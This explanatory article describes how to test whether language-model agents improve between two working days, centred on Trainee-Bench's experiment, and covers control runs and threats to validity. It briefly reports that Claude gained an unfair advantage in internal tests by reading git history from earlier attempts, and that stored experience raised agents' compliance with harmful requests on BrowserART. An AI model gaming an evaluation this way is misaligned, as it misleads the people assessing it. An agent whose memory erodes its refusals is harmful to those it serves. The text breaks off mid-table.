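# Measuring Whether Language-Model Agents Improve from One Day to the Next, and What It Shows About Agentic Capability

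## What a before-and-after test of an agent consists of

A language-model agent is a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Researchers mostly test agents on separate tasks. In a two-phase test, they instead score an agent on a batch of work, give it feedback, and score it again on similar work. They treat the difference between the two scores as evidence of whether the agent learns from experience.

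*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a before-and-after test in which the agent plays an office trainee. On the first simulated day, the agent works through a few jobs, such as auditing transactions and attending a scheduled meeting. The test software then points out the steps the agent missed. On the second day, the agent gets the same kinds of job in the same order, with different input data.

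Suppose an agent completes 40% of the required steps on the first day and 50% on the second. It may have learned something overnight, but the second day's files may also have been easier to search, and an agent often gets a different result when it repeats the same task. If it scores 40% on both days, it may be unable to learn from feedback. Alternatively, the feedback may have concerned a step that never came up again, or the software around the model may have lost the feedback between the two days. An unchanged score also doesn't show whether the agent is good at office work, since an agent could score 95% on both days. People disagree about whether a capable agent needs to learn on the job at all.

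### What an agent can carry from one day to the next

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Software called the harness runs this loop. It passes the task to the model, executes the tool calls that the model writes, and returns the results. A test of an agent is therefore always a test of the harness and model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Changes outside the model can have a large effect on the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, then 95% after the company fixed faults in the tasks and the grading and used a less constrained harness.

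The model itself consists of numbers called weights, which are set during training. In most products the weights are frozen, meaning they don't change while the model is in use. A model with frozen weights responds to input on Tuesday by the same rules as on Monday, so anything the agent carries over from Monday must reach the model as part of Tuesday's input.

That input has a maximum length, called the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long day's work can exceed it. Many harnesses then use compaction, in which a model summarises the history so far and the agent continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in its summaries and drops redundant tool outputs. Anthropic acknowledges that a summary can leave out a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

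An agent can also store information outside its context window. Here, "memory" means whatever an agent retains outside its weights from earlier work, such as notes, past transcripts and saved programs. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept notes on which attacks worked against which opponents and reread them after each context reset.

### Why an ordinary benchmark cannot detect learning

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading procedure. Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment, because leftovers from earlier attempts can distort the score. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to a code base) left by previous attempts. A benchmark of isolated tasks should prevent this, but a two-phase test measures the agent's ability to use earlier work.

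If the tester erases everything an agent has retained before each task, the test cannot show learning, however many tasks it includes. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call a system stateless if it responds only to the current task and has no access to its history, and they note that such a system cannot improve over a run "by construction".

The reset hides differences between models. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) removed it from two existing benchmarks without changing the tasks or grading. For one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, this meant that agents worked through up to 40 programming problems from public software projects in one continuous session. With resets, three models scored between 50.4% and 53.8%, and these scores did not predict which would do worse once the resets were removed. Without resets, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed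 within a percentage point of their earlier scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost more than five points.

The same experiment shows that experience can change how an agent works without changing its score. All three models opened 24% to 32% fewer files than they did in isolation, apparently because they reused what they had already learned about the code. Two of them did so without losing accuracy, but DeepSeek v4 Pro, which reduced its effort the most, made broad, poorly aimed edits. Measuring only success would miss the gains in efficiency, but effort alone is also misleading because DeepSeek's haste would look like skill.

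### Continual learning as an update rule

Researchers call the ability in question continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built on sequences of professional assignments, defines it as improving over time through accumulated experience while preserving useful earlier abilities. It also gives a formula that covers every way of doing so:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

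Here $\theta_n$ is the model's weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ is the state the agent stores outside the weights, and $e_n$ is the new experience, including any feedback. The update procedure $U_n$ takes all three and returns new weights and a new stored state. For the office trainee, $e_n$ would be the record of the first day and the list of missed steps, and $U_n$ would be whatever the harness does with them overnight.

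With frozen weights the formula shrinks to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

The weights come out as they went in, and only the stored state changes. How a change in storage becomes a change in behaviour is easiest to see in the notation of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They write the agent's output as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

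where $x$ is the new task, $M(x)$ is the part of memory that the harness retrieves for it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its fixed weights. On the first morning the memory is empty and the model sees only $x$. On the second it sees $x$ plus some retrieved notes. If the harness retrieves nothing, the agent on day two is the same agent as on day one, however much it wrote down in between. A lesson can thus fail to help because the agent never stored it, because the harness did not retrieve it, or because the model ignored it once it was there, and the second score looks the same in each case.

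In their position paper, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by where change takes place. A frozen system does not adapt. A first-level system accumulates information within a session and loses it when the session ends. A second-level system has an external store that persists between sessions, while its weights stay fixed. In a third-level system, the weights themselves change. The office trainee is a second-level system, as are most of the agents that researchers have put through two-phase tests.

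The update rule does not guarantee that an update improves the agent. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts any agent as a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", which would include an agent that gets steadily worse. A two-phase test needs the stricter definition in *Continual Learning Exam* because the test measures performance.

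The requirement to preserve earlier abilities comes from research on neural networks. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. According to French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. The network stored everything in one shared set of weights, so adjusting them for the new sums overwrote what it had learned about the old ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) describes the same mechanism in modern deep networks. Several studies had reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, causes much less forgetting than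 training on worked examples, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that models trained this way on a series of image-and-text reasoning tasks still forgot catastrophically. An agent with frozen weights can't forget in this way, but it can still get worse, for example by acting on a bad note.

### The five parts of a two-phase test

Every two-phase test has the same five parts, and a mistake in any of them changes what the final number means.

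1. The first tasks supply the experience, so they must contain something to learn. Asawa and colleagues admit a task to their benchmark only if systems start well below the maximum score and if its problems share a hidden regularity that no model could have picked up in training. One of their tasks uses a database with deliberately obscure table names, whose conventions the agent has to work out by querying it. If an agent already does nearly everything right on the first day, a flat second score means only that there was little left to gain.

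2. The feedback tells the agent how it did. After a failed submission, *Continual Learning Exam* can name the broad category of requirement that the work missed, while the detailed checklist and the reference answers stay hidden. Feedback that contains the answer turns the second score into a measure of copying, and feedback too vague to act on leaves a flat score without much meaning.

3. The agent keeps something from the first phase, and what it keeps can be wrong. In one of the sessions that Froger and colleagues ran, an agent wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts and had it stop at 130 records; later tasks reused the script, limit included. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own stored instructions, warns that a single faulty update can spread in this way through many subsequent decisions. Loss is the opposite danger. If the harness drops the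 useful lesson during compaction, a low second score reflects a fault in the harness, and a reader who blames the model has misread it.

4. The second tasks must resemble the first closely enough for the experience to be of use. Identical tasks would let the agent succeed by repeating stored answers, while unrelated ones would make even an excellent learner look as if it had learned nothing. For this reason Asawa and colleagues reject the cheap method of stringing together items from existing benchmarks, whose authors chose them to be diverse and independent.

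5. The comparison yields the number. The simplest is the second score minus the first, the raw change, and it mixes learning with luck and with any difference in difficulty between the two days. A better one also gives the second tasks to a copy of the agent without the experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on a sequence of AI research problems, starts that copy in a new session with an empty workspace and otherwise matches the model, the task, the environment, the time allowed and the grading. Without such a control, a rise may show nothing more than an easier second day.

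The third part deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because testers seldom see it fail. Froger and colleagues found a slight sign of such a failure in their programming sessions. DeepSeek v4 Pro had been using 29% of the output it needed when it started each task fresh. In the two tasks after each compaction, that figure rose to 46%, with no recovery in its success rate. The summaries had evidently omitted some of the information that let the agent work quickly, and the success rate alone did not reveal this loss.

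### What depends on the answer

Employers expect new staff to get better at the job, but a frozen model without memory does not. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a coding assistant with this limitation. It does not know about software libraries released after its training, never picks up a team's conventions, and repeats a mistake however often its users correct it. A two-phase test checks on a small scale whether an agent with memory does better. Two days is a short trial for judging improvement over several months, but if an agent cannot use Monday's corrections on Tuesday, there is little reason to expect it to improve over the longer period.

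Safety testing also depends on the answer. Developers generally test a system before they release it, and Pacchiardi and colleagues object that this treats the system as finished when it keeps adapting in use. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give the objection some support. They gave each of seven models a memory of experience from harmless tasks, without changing the weights, and measured how often the agents complied with harmful requests. The rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks they used. On BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for agents that operate a web browser, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%.

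A longer input might have caused this by itself, so the team ran a control with a second memory method, under which GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART had reached 51%. They removed the retrieved experience and padded the instructions to the same length. The rate fell back to 38%, almost exactly where it had started, so the increase came from the content of the memory. The stored records were examples of carrying out tasks, and they made the agents more likely to act where they would otherwise have refused. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse harmless requests.

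A safety test run on an agent with an empty memory may therefore no longer describe that agent after a few weeks of use. How easily a developer can repair the damage depends on which term of the update rule has changed. The developer can delete a harmful document from the stored state $s_n$, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights $\theta_n$.

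## The Day 1 and Day 2 experiment in Trainee-Bench

The office-trainee test is part of Trainee-Bench, a benchmark that a group of Chinese universities and laboratories released in January 2026 and presented in revised form at the ACL computational linguistics conference that July. Most of the benchmark measures how well an agent handles a single day in an unfamiliar office. One experiment adds a second day, and in it two models scored lower after feedback than before.

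### How the benchmark generates office work

Fu and colleagues wrote 181 task templates by hand. A template fixes the logic of a job, such as auditing transactions, and leaves the particulars open. A program fills them in from a random seed, a number that determines all its random choices:

$$\{P, D\} = F(\text{seed}), \qquad \{P, D\} \xrightarrow{\;r\;} \{T, C, K\}$$

The program $F$ produces a set of colleagues $P$ and a set of data $D$, including names, file paths and schedules. The template $r$ then turns these into an instruction $T$ for the agent, a list $C$ of checkpoints for the grader, and the clues $K$ that the agent needs to finish the job. Changing the seed produces a new version of the same job.

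The templates cover four kinds of work: analysing information, managing time, monitoring and making enquiries, and solving planning problems such as how to spend an advertising budget.

The agent has to find the clues itself, either in manuals on the company's cloud drive or by asking simulated colleagues. One colleague, a marketing manager named Sarah Thomas, is instructed only to point the agent to the right handbook when asked. In a sample exchange, the agent asks her which channels would suit a $10,000 campaign aimed at students in Beijing, and she replies only with the location of the advertising handbook. An agent that neither asks her nor searches the drive has to guess how the company wants the job done.

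The benchmark combines two to six of these tasks into a scenario, which is one working day with deadlines. Some tasks interrupt others. For example, a meeting starts at a fixed time even if the agent hasn't finished its audit. Some assignments appear only during a meeting, so an agent that misses it never learns of them. In the project's code, KnowledgeXLab's *EvoEnv*, a virtual clock moves forward with every tool call, so aimless searching uses up the day.

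Because the names, files and figures change with the seed, an agent can't do well on a second version of a job by repeating its first answers. The procedure stays the same, including which department to ask, which kind of manual to look for and whose permission to get. Asawa and colleagues require a hidden regularity, arguing that without one a stronger model with no memory may do better. The experiment partly meets this requirement, because a new employee could not know the company's procedures in advance. But much of the planning work depends on general skill at calculation and optimisation, which a day in the office is unlikely to improve.

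### The checkpoint score

The grader checks each task against its list of intermediate steps. For a scenario with $N$ tasks, where the agent passes $k_i$ of the $n_i$ checkpoints in task $i$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose the day consists of an audit, a meeting and an advertising plan. The agent passes three of four checkpoints on the audit, both checkpoints on the meeting, and one of five on the plan:

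$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{1}{5}\right) = 0.65$$

The benchmark's checkpoint score is the average of $S$ over all scenarios. Fu and colleagues also report a success rate, which counts only fully completed tasks and would be one in three here.

Every task has the same weight in $S$, however many checkpoints it has, so a checkpoint in a short task is worth more than one in a long task. The score can therefore fall even when an agent passes more checkpoints. If the same agent passes two more checkpoints in the advertising plan the next day but one fewer in the meeting, its total rises from six to seven, but its score falls to 0.62.

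### The two working days

For the learning experiment, Fu and colleagues prepared 50 scenarios with two days each. Each one runs as follows:

1. The agent works through the first day's tasks, and the software scores them.
2. The software lists the checkpoints that the agent missed and gives feedback on each.
3. The agent reviews this feedback together with the record of what it did, and writes down lessons.
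4. The agent works through a second day with the same types of task, in the same number and order, but with new names, files and figures. It can use its lessons.
5. The software scores the second day, and the researchers subtract the first score from the second.

The paper gives an example of feedback on a job involving the company website. The agent had missed three checkpoints: asking human resources (HR) who maintained the site, discussing a solution with that person, and requesting an authorisation code from a manager. In the feedback, the agent was told to ask HR who was responsible for the site, describe the problem clearly to that person (for instance, that the website's database was almost full), and seek authorisation from the engineering managers.

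This feedback refers to departments and roles, so most of it would still apply after a new seed changed everyone's name. It is also specific to one job. An agent that stored it word for word could use it to handle the website on the second day, but the feedback would help little with an audit unless the agent drew a broader lesson from it, such as "find out who is responsible before acting".

### How MUSE turns a day's work into lessons

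Both models ran in MUSE ("Memory-Utilizing and Self-Evolving"), the harness that drew such lessons. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed it to improve an agent without changing the model's weights, as they describe in *Learning on the Job*. Several of them also worked on Trainee-Bench.

MUSE uses two agents. The first splits a task into sub-tasks and attempts them one by one. The second, called the Reflect Agent, checks each attempt by reading the transcript and using tools to inspect the result, for example to see whether a file exists and is complete. If the attempt succeeded, the Reflect Agent writes up the steps as a reusable procedure. If it failed, the Reflect Agent writes a report on the cause, and the first agent plans again. After the task ends, the Reflect Agent reviews the full transcript, adds broader lessons, and merges or removes duplicate entries.

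The results go into three stores, which reach the model in different ways:

- Procedural memory holds instructions for sub-tasks that the agent has completed successfully, such as logging in to the company's chat program. The agent sees an index of these procedures and opens one when it wants the details.
- Strategic memory pairs a difficulty with a way of dealing with it. One entry advises marking information as "Not Available" when the agent cannot verify it, to avoid inventing an answer. MUSE puts the whole of this store into the model's instructions at the start.
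- Tool memory holds advice on individual tools, such as refreshing the view of a web page after clicking on it. Part of this advice appears automatically whenever the agent uses the tool.

The choice of store matters because the model sees strategic memory during every task, so a poor entry there can do harm even in unrelated tasks, while a poor procedure does harm only if the agent opens it. Fu and colleagues don't specify which store received the lessons from the daily feedback.

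Trainee-Bench also used MUSE differently from how it was originally intended. Yang and colleagues built MUSE to judge its own work without outside feedback and to save a new procedure as soon as a sub-task succeeded. If this second feature was active in Trainee-Bench, an agent could use procedures saved on the morning of Day 1 that same afternoon. The Day 1 score would then include some learning that the comparison between the days would miss.

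MUSE had improved agents in earlier tests. Yang and colleagues ran an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash three times through 18 tasks from TheAgentCompany, another benchmark of simulated office work. They repeated the whole experiment five times and averaged the scores, which rose with each pass. By the third pass, the agent was more than 10% ahead of a version without memory. Because the tasks were the same each time, the agent could benefit from remembering particular solutions. The team then gave it 12 difficult new tasks. With the memory from the earlier tasks, it passed 24 of 59 checkpoints, compared with 18 without it. This difference is modest evidence that lessons from MUSE can help with new work.

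### The scores

The two models in the learning experiment were GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fu and colleagues report the following checkpoint scores:

| Tasks | GPT-4o, Day 1 | GPT-4o, Day 2 | GPT-4o, change | DeepSeek-R1, Day 1 | DeepSeek-R1, Day 2 | DeepSeek-R1, change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
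| Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The paper uses "gain" to mean only the raw change. The tasks had been sorted into easy and hard by a manual analysis that took into account how many steps and tool calls they needed. Hard tasks also hide more of the necessary information, and some require the agent to set up and solve an optimisation problem.

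Both models did worse on easy tasks on the second day and slightly better on hard ones. The losses were about three to four times as large as the improvements.

In the table, DeepSeek-R1's overall score on Day 2 (0.33) is higher than its scores on both easy tasks (0.28) and hard tasks (0.24), although an average of two groups should normally lie between them. Uneven weighting could explain this. The overall score averages within each scenario first, so a task in a two-task scenario counts three times as much as one in a six-task scenario. The figure could also be an error, and Fu and colleagues don't comment on it. It is therefore safer to compare the two models on easy and hard tasks separately than on their overall scores.

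### Why the lessons may have failed

Fu and colleagues read the agent's lessons and offer a two-part explanation. First, the agent derives its lessons from checkpoints it missed on Day 1, but the scenarios vary, so on Day 2 it may fail at a different checkpoint, where those lessons do not help. Second, an agent that does well on easy tasks receives little feedback about them, and the few lessons it draws may mislead it. On hard tasks it fails more often and so collects more lessons, which help a little.

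A mismatch would do more damage on easy tasks than on hard ones. On hard tasks GPT-4o missed about 80% of checkpoints, or four out of five on a task with five checkpoints. If it misses four on each day, at least three of them must be the same, so most of the Day 1 feedback concerns something that will go wrong again. On easy tasks it missed about two in five, and the two it misses on Day 1 could both be different from the two it misses on Day 2.

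The mismatch can explain why scores on easy tasks did not rise, but not why they fell. An agent with a useless lesson should do about as well as an agent with no lesson, unless the lesson distracts it. The explanation for the fall therefore depends on the claim that lessons mislead an agent when it has few of them, and DeepSeek-R1's results fit that claim poorly. It scored only 0.40 on easy tasks on the first day, so it missed about 60% of the checkpoints and had plenty of feedback to learn from. Its score on those tasks still fell by 0.12, slightly more than GPT-4o's. Fu and colleagues also don't report how often a lesson matched a later failure or give an example of a lesson that misled an agent.

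Misleading lessons remain plausible, because Asawa and colleagues tested frontier models with several kinds of memory and found that the agents often overfitted to what they had just observed. In an office, for example, an agent that missed an authorisation on Monday might seek authorisation for everything on Tuesday and run out of time.

Fu and colleagues conclude from these results that agents need better "mechanisms for robust exploration and experience internalization". They attribute the weak performance to intrinsic limitations of language models, including an inability to synthesise and use past experience. They cite as support a separate experiment in which human hints raised GPT-4o's score on hard tasks far more than its own lessons did.

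The table does not fully support this conclusion. Before a lesson could affect the second day, MUSE had to extract it from the feedback, store it and present it to the model at the right moment. A failure at any of these steps would produce the same low score as the model's inability to use its experience. The experiment measures internalisation only through the Day 2 score, so it cannot show where the process broke down.

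### What the experiment leaves out

The most serious omission is a control run in which an agent does the Day 2 tasks with an empty memory. Without one, we can't rule out that the Day 2 tasks were harder. Neither the ACL version of the paper nor the front page of KnowledgeXLab's repository reports such a run. This is surprising, since Yang and colleagues had included an agent without memory in their own tests of MUSE.

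The table has no error bars, and Fu and colleagues don't mention repeating the experiment. Their single-day test gives some indication of how much scores can change for reasons other than learning. GPT-4o scored 0.38 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.32, both 0.04 below their Day 1 scores in the learning experiment. The two tests used different scenarios and harnesses, but neither gave the models lessons from a previous day. The 0.04 difference is as large as the improvement on hard tasks in the learning experiment.

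The choice of models is another limitation. The January version of the paper covered only GPT-4o, and the ACL version added DeepSeek-R1. Fu and colleagues say they chose models of intermediate performance, but the two came seventh and ninth out of ten on the checkpoint score in the single-day test. The learning experiment did not include GLM-5, which led that test with 0.72, or Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 0.63. Learning from feedback requires an agent to work out why it failed and to recognise when the same situation comes up again. Stronger models may be better at both, so the result for these two is weak evidence of how stronger models would perform.

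Finally, the experiment used a single memory framework, which Fu and colleagues attribute to limited time and computing resources. The choice of framework can change the result greatly. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) compared several ways of storing and retrieving experience. One of them, Memento, retrieves past cases whose wording resembles the new task. It helped in many settings, but with one combination of model and harness it lowered the score on software engineering tasks by 36.3 points. Another, ReasoningBank, stores general strategies in plain language, as MUSE does in part. It raised the average score of each of the three models by only 0.4 to 3.6 points, and it lowered scores on some kinds of task. A researcher who tried only one of these methods in one setting could therefore conclude that experience helps, does nothing, or does serious harm.

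In November 2026, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* reported on tests of stronger models with a different design. It ran five agents, including ones based on Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with and without their earlier experience. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the agents scored an average of 24 points higher with experience than without, on a scale normalized across problems. By the deadline, the difference had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience. Experience had mainly helped them reach good solutions sooner. Trainee-Bench records how many steps an agent takes, but Fu and colleagues report only checkpoint scores for the two days, so their table would not show this kind of saving.

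Such work remains hard for newer agents, even with feedback. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and harness on its professional assignments, with feedback after a failed attempt and a chance to revise. The best combination completed 47.67% of the levels. That figure measures how much the agent achieved with help, but not how much of that came from experience.

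## What the second score must be compared with

An agent's memory is only one of the things that can change between the first and second days of a test. Education researchers had the same problem when they tested pupils before and after a lesson. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) lists the ways such a comparison can mislead, and nearly all of them apply to agents.

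### The one-group before-and-after design

Campbell and Stanley write the simplest before-and-after study as

$$O_1 \quad X \quad O_2$$

Campbell and Stanley describe a design in which the researcher observes a group ($O_1$), does something to it ($X$), and observes it again ($O_2$). They present this design as a "bad example", though they would still use it where nothing better is possible. In one of their cases, a study from 1940, students were reading Nazi propaganda when France fell. Campbell and Stanley think the news is more likely than the propaganda to have changed the students' attitudes.

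In Trainee-Bench, $O_1$ is the Day 1 score, $X$ is the feedback and the lessons the agent draws from it, and $O_2$ is the Day 2 score. The main threats translate as follows:

| Threat | In a classroom | In a test of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| History: something else happens between the two measurements | France falls while the students are reading | A website or database that the agent relies on changes overnight |
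| Maturation: time alone changes the subjects | Pupils grow older, hungrier or more tired | The record of the session grows, and the model handles long input less well |
| Testing: taking one test affects the next | New test-takers gain as much as three to five IQ points on a second test, without learning which answers were wrong | The agent remembers where the files are, even if it received no feedback |
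| Instrumentation: the measurement changes | A teacher marks the second pile of essays more harshly | The second day's tasks are harder, or a new version of the grading model applies a stricter standard |
| Regression: extreme scores drift back towards the average | The weakest pupils do better on a retest without any help | The tester repeats only the tasks that the agent failed, and it passes some of them by luck |
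| Mortality: some subjects drop out | Weak students leave before the final exam | Runs with a long memory crash more often, and the tester leaves them out of the average |

Campbell and Stanley suggest checking the grader by shuffling the first and second sets of essays together and marking them without knowing which came first. A tester can do the same with an agent's transcripts.

A longer record can lower an agent's score substantially. When Froger and colleagues let programming agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history from earlier tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than when it started each task fresh. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 points and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. With a shorter window and regular summaries, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly matched their fresh-start scores. James Madison University's *Threats to Validity* handout describes a classroom parallel, in which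 students sit through a six-hour workshop and then answer a 100-item test at random because they want to leave, so the workshop appears to have taught them nothing. An agent's unchanged score on the second day may likewise combine the benefit of a useful lesson with the harm from a long record.

Regression needs some arithmetic. If two tests have the same average $\mu$ and the same spread, and their scores correlate at $\rho$, then the best prediction for someone who scored $O_1$ on the first is

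$$\mathbb{E}[O_2] = \mu + \rho\,(O_1 - \mu)$$

Campbell and Stanley give an example in which the average score is 10 and the correlation between two tests is 0.5. Pupils who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, though nobody has taught them anything. Such regression is a weak explanation for the somewhat similar pattern in Trainee-Bench's results, where scores fell on the easy tasks and rose on the hard ones. Fu and colleagues sorted the tasks by features such as the number of steps, and Campbell and Stanley expect less regression in a group chosen for reasons other than its score. Regression would be a strong explanation if a tester had picked the tasks with the lowest first-day scores and then reported that those scores improved.

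### What a control run changes

A control group doesn't receive the treatment but is exposed to the same other influences as the treated group, so it shows how much people improve without treatment. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, cites a review of depression studies in which patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 10% to 15% before they received any treatment. A 10% improvement after therapy may therefore not be due to the therapy.

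The basic control for an agent is the run with an empty memory, which Fu and colleagues don't report. The table below takes GPT-4o's overall scores from Trainee-Bench and adds invented control scores to show what difference such a run would make:

| Day 1 | Day 2 with memory | Day 2 without memory (invented) | Raw change | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
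| 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

If the agent without memory had scored 0.30, the second day was much harder and memory helped by 0.06. If it had scored 0.42, the two days were equally hard and memory did harm. The raw change is the same in every row because it is the sum of two quantities:

$$\underbrace{M_2 - O_1}_{\text{raw change}} = \underbrace{(M_2 - N_2)}_{\text{gain}} + \underbrace{(N_2 - O_1)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

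Here $M_2$ is the second-day score with memory and $N_2$ is the second-day score without it. In the top row, this is $-0.06 = 0.06 - 0.12$. A test without a control measures only the sum, and repeating the test won't separate the parts of that sum.

An agent with frozen weights can serve as its own control, because the tester can delete its memory and restore the environment. In studies of pupils, by contrast, Campbell and Stanley warn that the effects of an earlier treatment usually can't be erased, so a researcher can't teach a class something and then use the same class as the untaught group. They recommend assigning pupils to the two groups at random instead.

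### Five versions of the second day

Campbell and Stanley also point out that comparing a treatment with "no treatment" is an oversimplification, because the control group spends the time doing something. An agent with memory differs from an agent without it in several ways at once. It has worked in the office before, it has received feedback, and its input is longer. To separate these, a tester can give the same second-day tasks to five versions of the agent, keeping the model, harness, time limit and grader fixed. The scores here are again invented:

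| What the agent has on Day 2 | Score (invented) |
|---|---:|
| Its own notes from Day 1, written with feedback | 0.36 |
| Its own notes from Day 1, written without feedback | 0.32 |
| Irrelevant notes of the same length | 0.27 |
| No notes | 0.30 |
| Notes written by an expert | 0.50 |

The gain from memory is 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06, and the middle rows divide it into three parts:

$$0.06 = \underbrace{(0.36-0.32)}_{\text{feedback}} + \underbrace{(0.32-0.27)}_{\text{having done the work}} + \underbrace{(0.27-0.30)}_{\text{extra text}}$$

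In this example, the feedback added 0.04 to the score, and experience of the office added 0.05 without feedback. Having more to read lowered the score by 0.03. A tester who ran only the version with feedback and the version with no notes would find the net gain of 0.06 but might credit all of it to the feedback.

The expert's notes are a separate test of whether the agent could have used good lessons if it had had them. Here they raise the score by 0.20, so most of the possible benefit was lost when the agent wrote, stored or retrieved its own notes. If the expert's notes had made no difference, improving the agent's memory would be pointless until someone found out why. The human hints in Trainee-Bench served a similar purpose. The research group Epoch AI ran both a strategy-guide condition and ablated runs for its game benchmark EBR-bench.

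Testers often leave out the irrelevant notes, perhaps because it seems obvious that they would have no effect. That may be true on average. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested whether a stored memory affects which news outlets a model cites, and used a memory about a houseplant as a placebo. Across six models, the placebo produced no detectable change in any of five measures. Individual models did sometimes respond to it, however. Fable cited right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often, though this comparison was not corrected for the number of tests. Testers who run a two-phase test on a single model could mistake such a response for learning.

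In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the disturbance more directly. A model answered each question twice with the same four background documents, once with an extra memory of a past web page and once without. A memory raised the score by 0.33 more on questions whose answer it contained than on similar questions whose answer it lacked. But memories paired with questions at random also changed results. They helped in 11.8% of the cases the model had got wrong without them, and hurt in 14.5% of those it had got right. Some of these pages were relevant, so the figures overstate the effect of adding text. Moving a memory to a different place in the input changed 10% of the verdicts on whether it helped. The experiment had no placebo of equal length, so the researchers don't claim to have completely isolated the effect of content.

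A tester can also damage the memory on purpose. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained agents to keep notes in files during long tasks, then tampered with the files when the agent lost its earlier context. Blanking the files lowered the success rate by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. Since the wrong notes were nearly as bad as none, the agents had evidently been using the content of the original notes.

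The same kind of test can also give the opposite result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) studied robot-control models that had to remember facts such as a colour. Memory gave a modest improvement when the robot's view was blacked out. In a related task, reloading the stored memory with a tiny numerical change altered 11.9% of outcomes. Swapping in a memory of the same fact altered 13.1%, and a memory of a different fact altered 14.2%. If the robots had relied on the fact, the last figure should have been clearly higher than the other two. A gain from memory doesn't by itself show that the system used what it was supposed to remember.

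Even a comparison with a no-memory run can change a conclusion. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) compared storing a code-repair agent's skills in one shared memory with sorting them by type of task. Over 27 randomly ordered sequences, average performance with sorting was 0.063 higher than with the shared memory, and 0.055 higher than for an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than no learning, which comparing only the two memories would not have shown.

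### Swapping the two days

A tester can also give half the agents task set A on the first day and set B on the second, and the other half the reverse. Campbell and Stanley trace this "rotation experiment" to education research published in 1916. Suppose that set B is harder than set A by $d$, and that an agent improves by $L$ on its second day. The raw changes are

$$A \to B:\; L - d \qquad\qquad B \to A:\; L + d$$

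and their average is $L$. The difference in difficulty cancels, but $L$ still includes whatever else comes with being second, such as a longer context, so swapping doesn't replace the run without memory. It also assumes that experience with A helps on B as much as experience with B helps on A. If a day of simple audits prepares an agent for complicated ones but not vice versa, the two orders will show different gains, and the tester should report them separately.

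Testing five versions in two orders takes ten second-day runs for each scenario. Trainee-Bench's 50 scenarios would need 500 runs before any repetition, which helps explain why few testers do all of this. If money is limited, the no-memory run is the most important to keep, followed by the run with irrelevant notes, because these two establish whether there is a gain for the other versions to help explain.

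### Continual Learning Bench

The most developed test built around a no-memory control is Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues, mostly at UC Berkeley and the data company Snorkel AI, published in June 2026. It replaces the two days with a longer sequence of related problems and runs each system twice, with and without access to its history. There are six tasks:

| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | Reward |
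|---|---:|---|---|
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels exist, including ones that are silent for now | Overlap between reported and true occupied frequencies |
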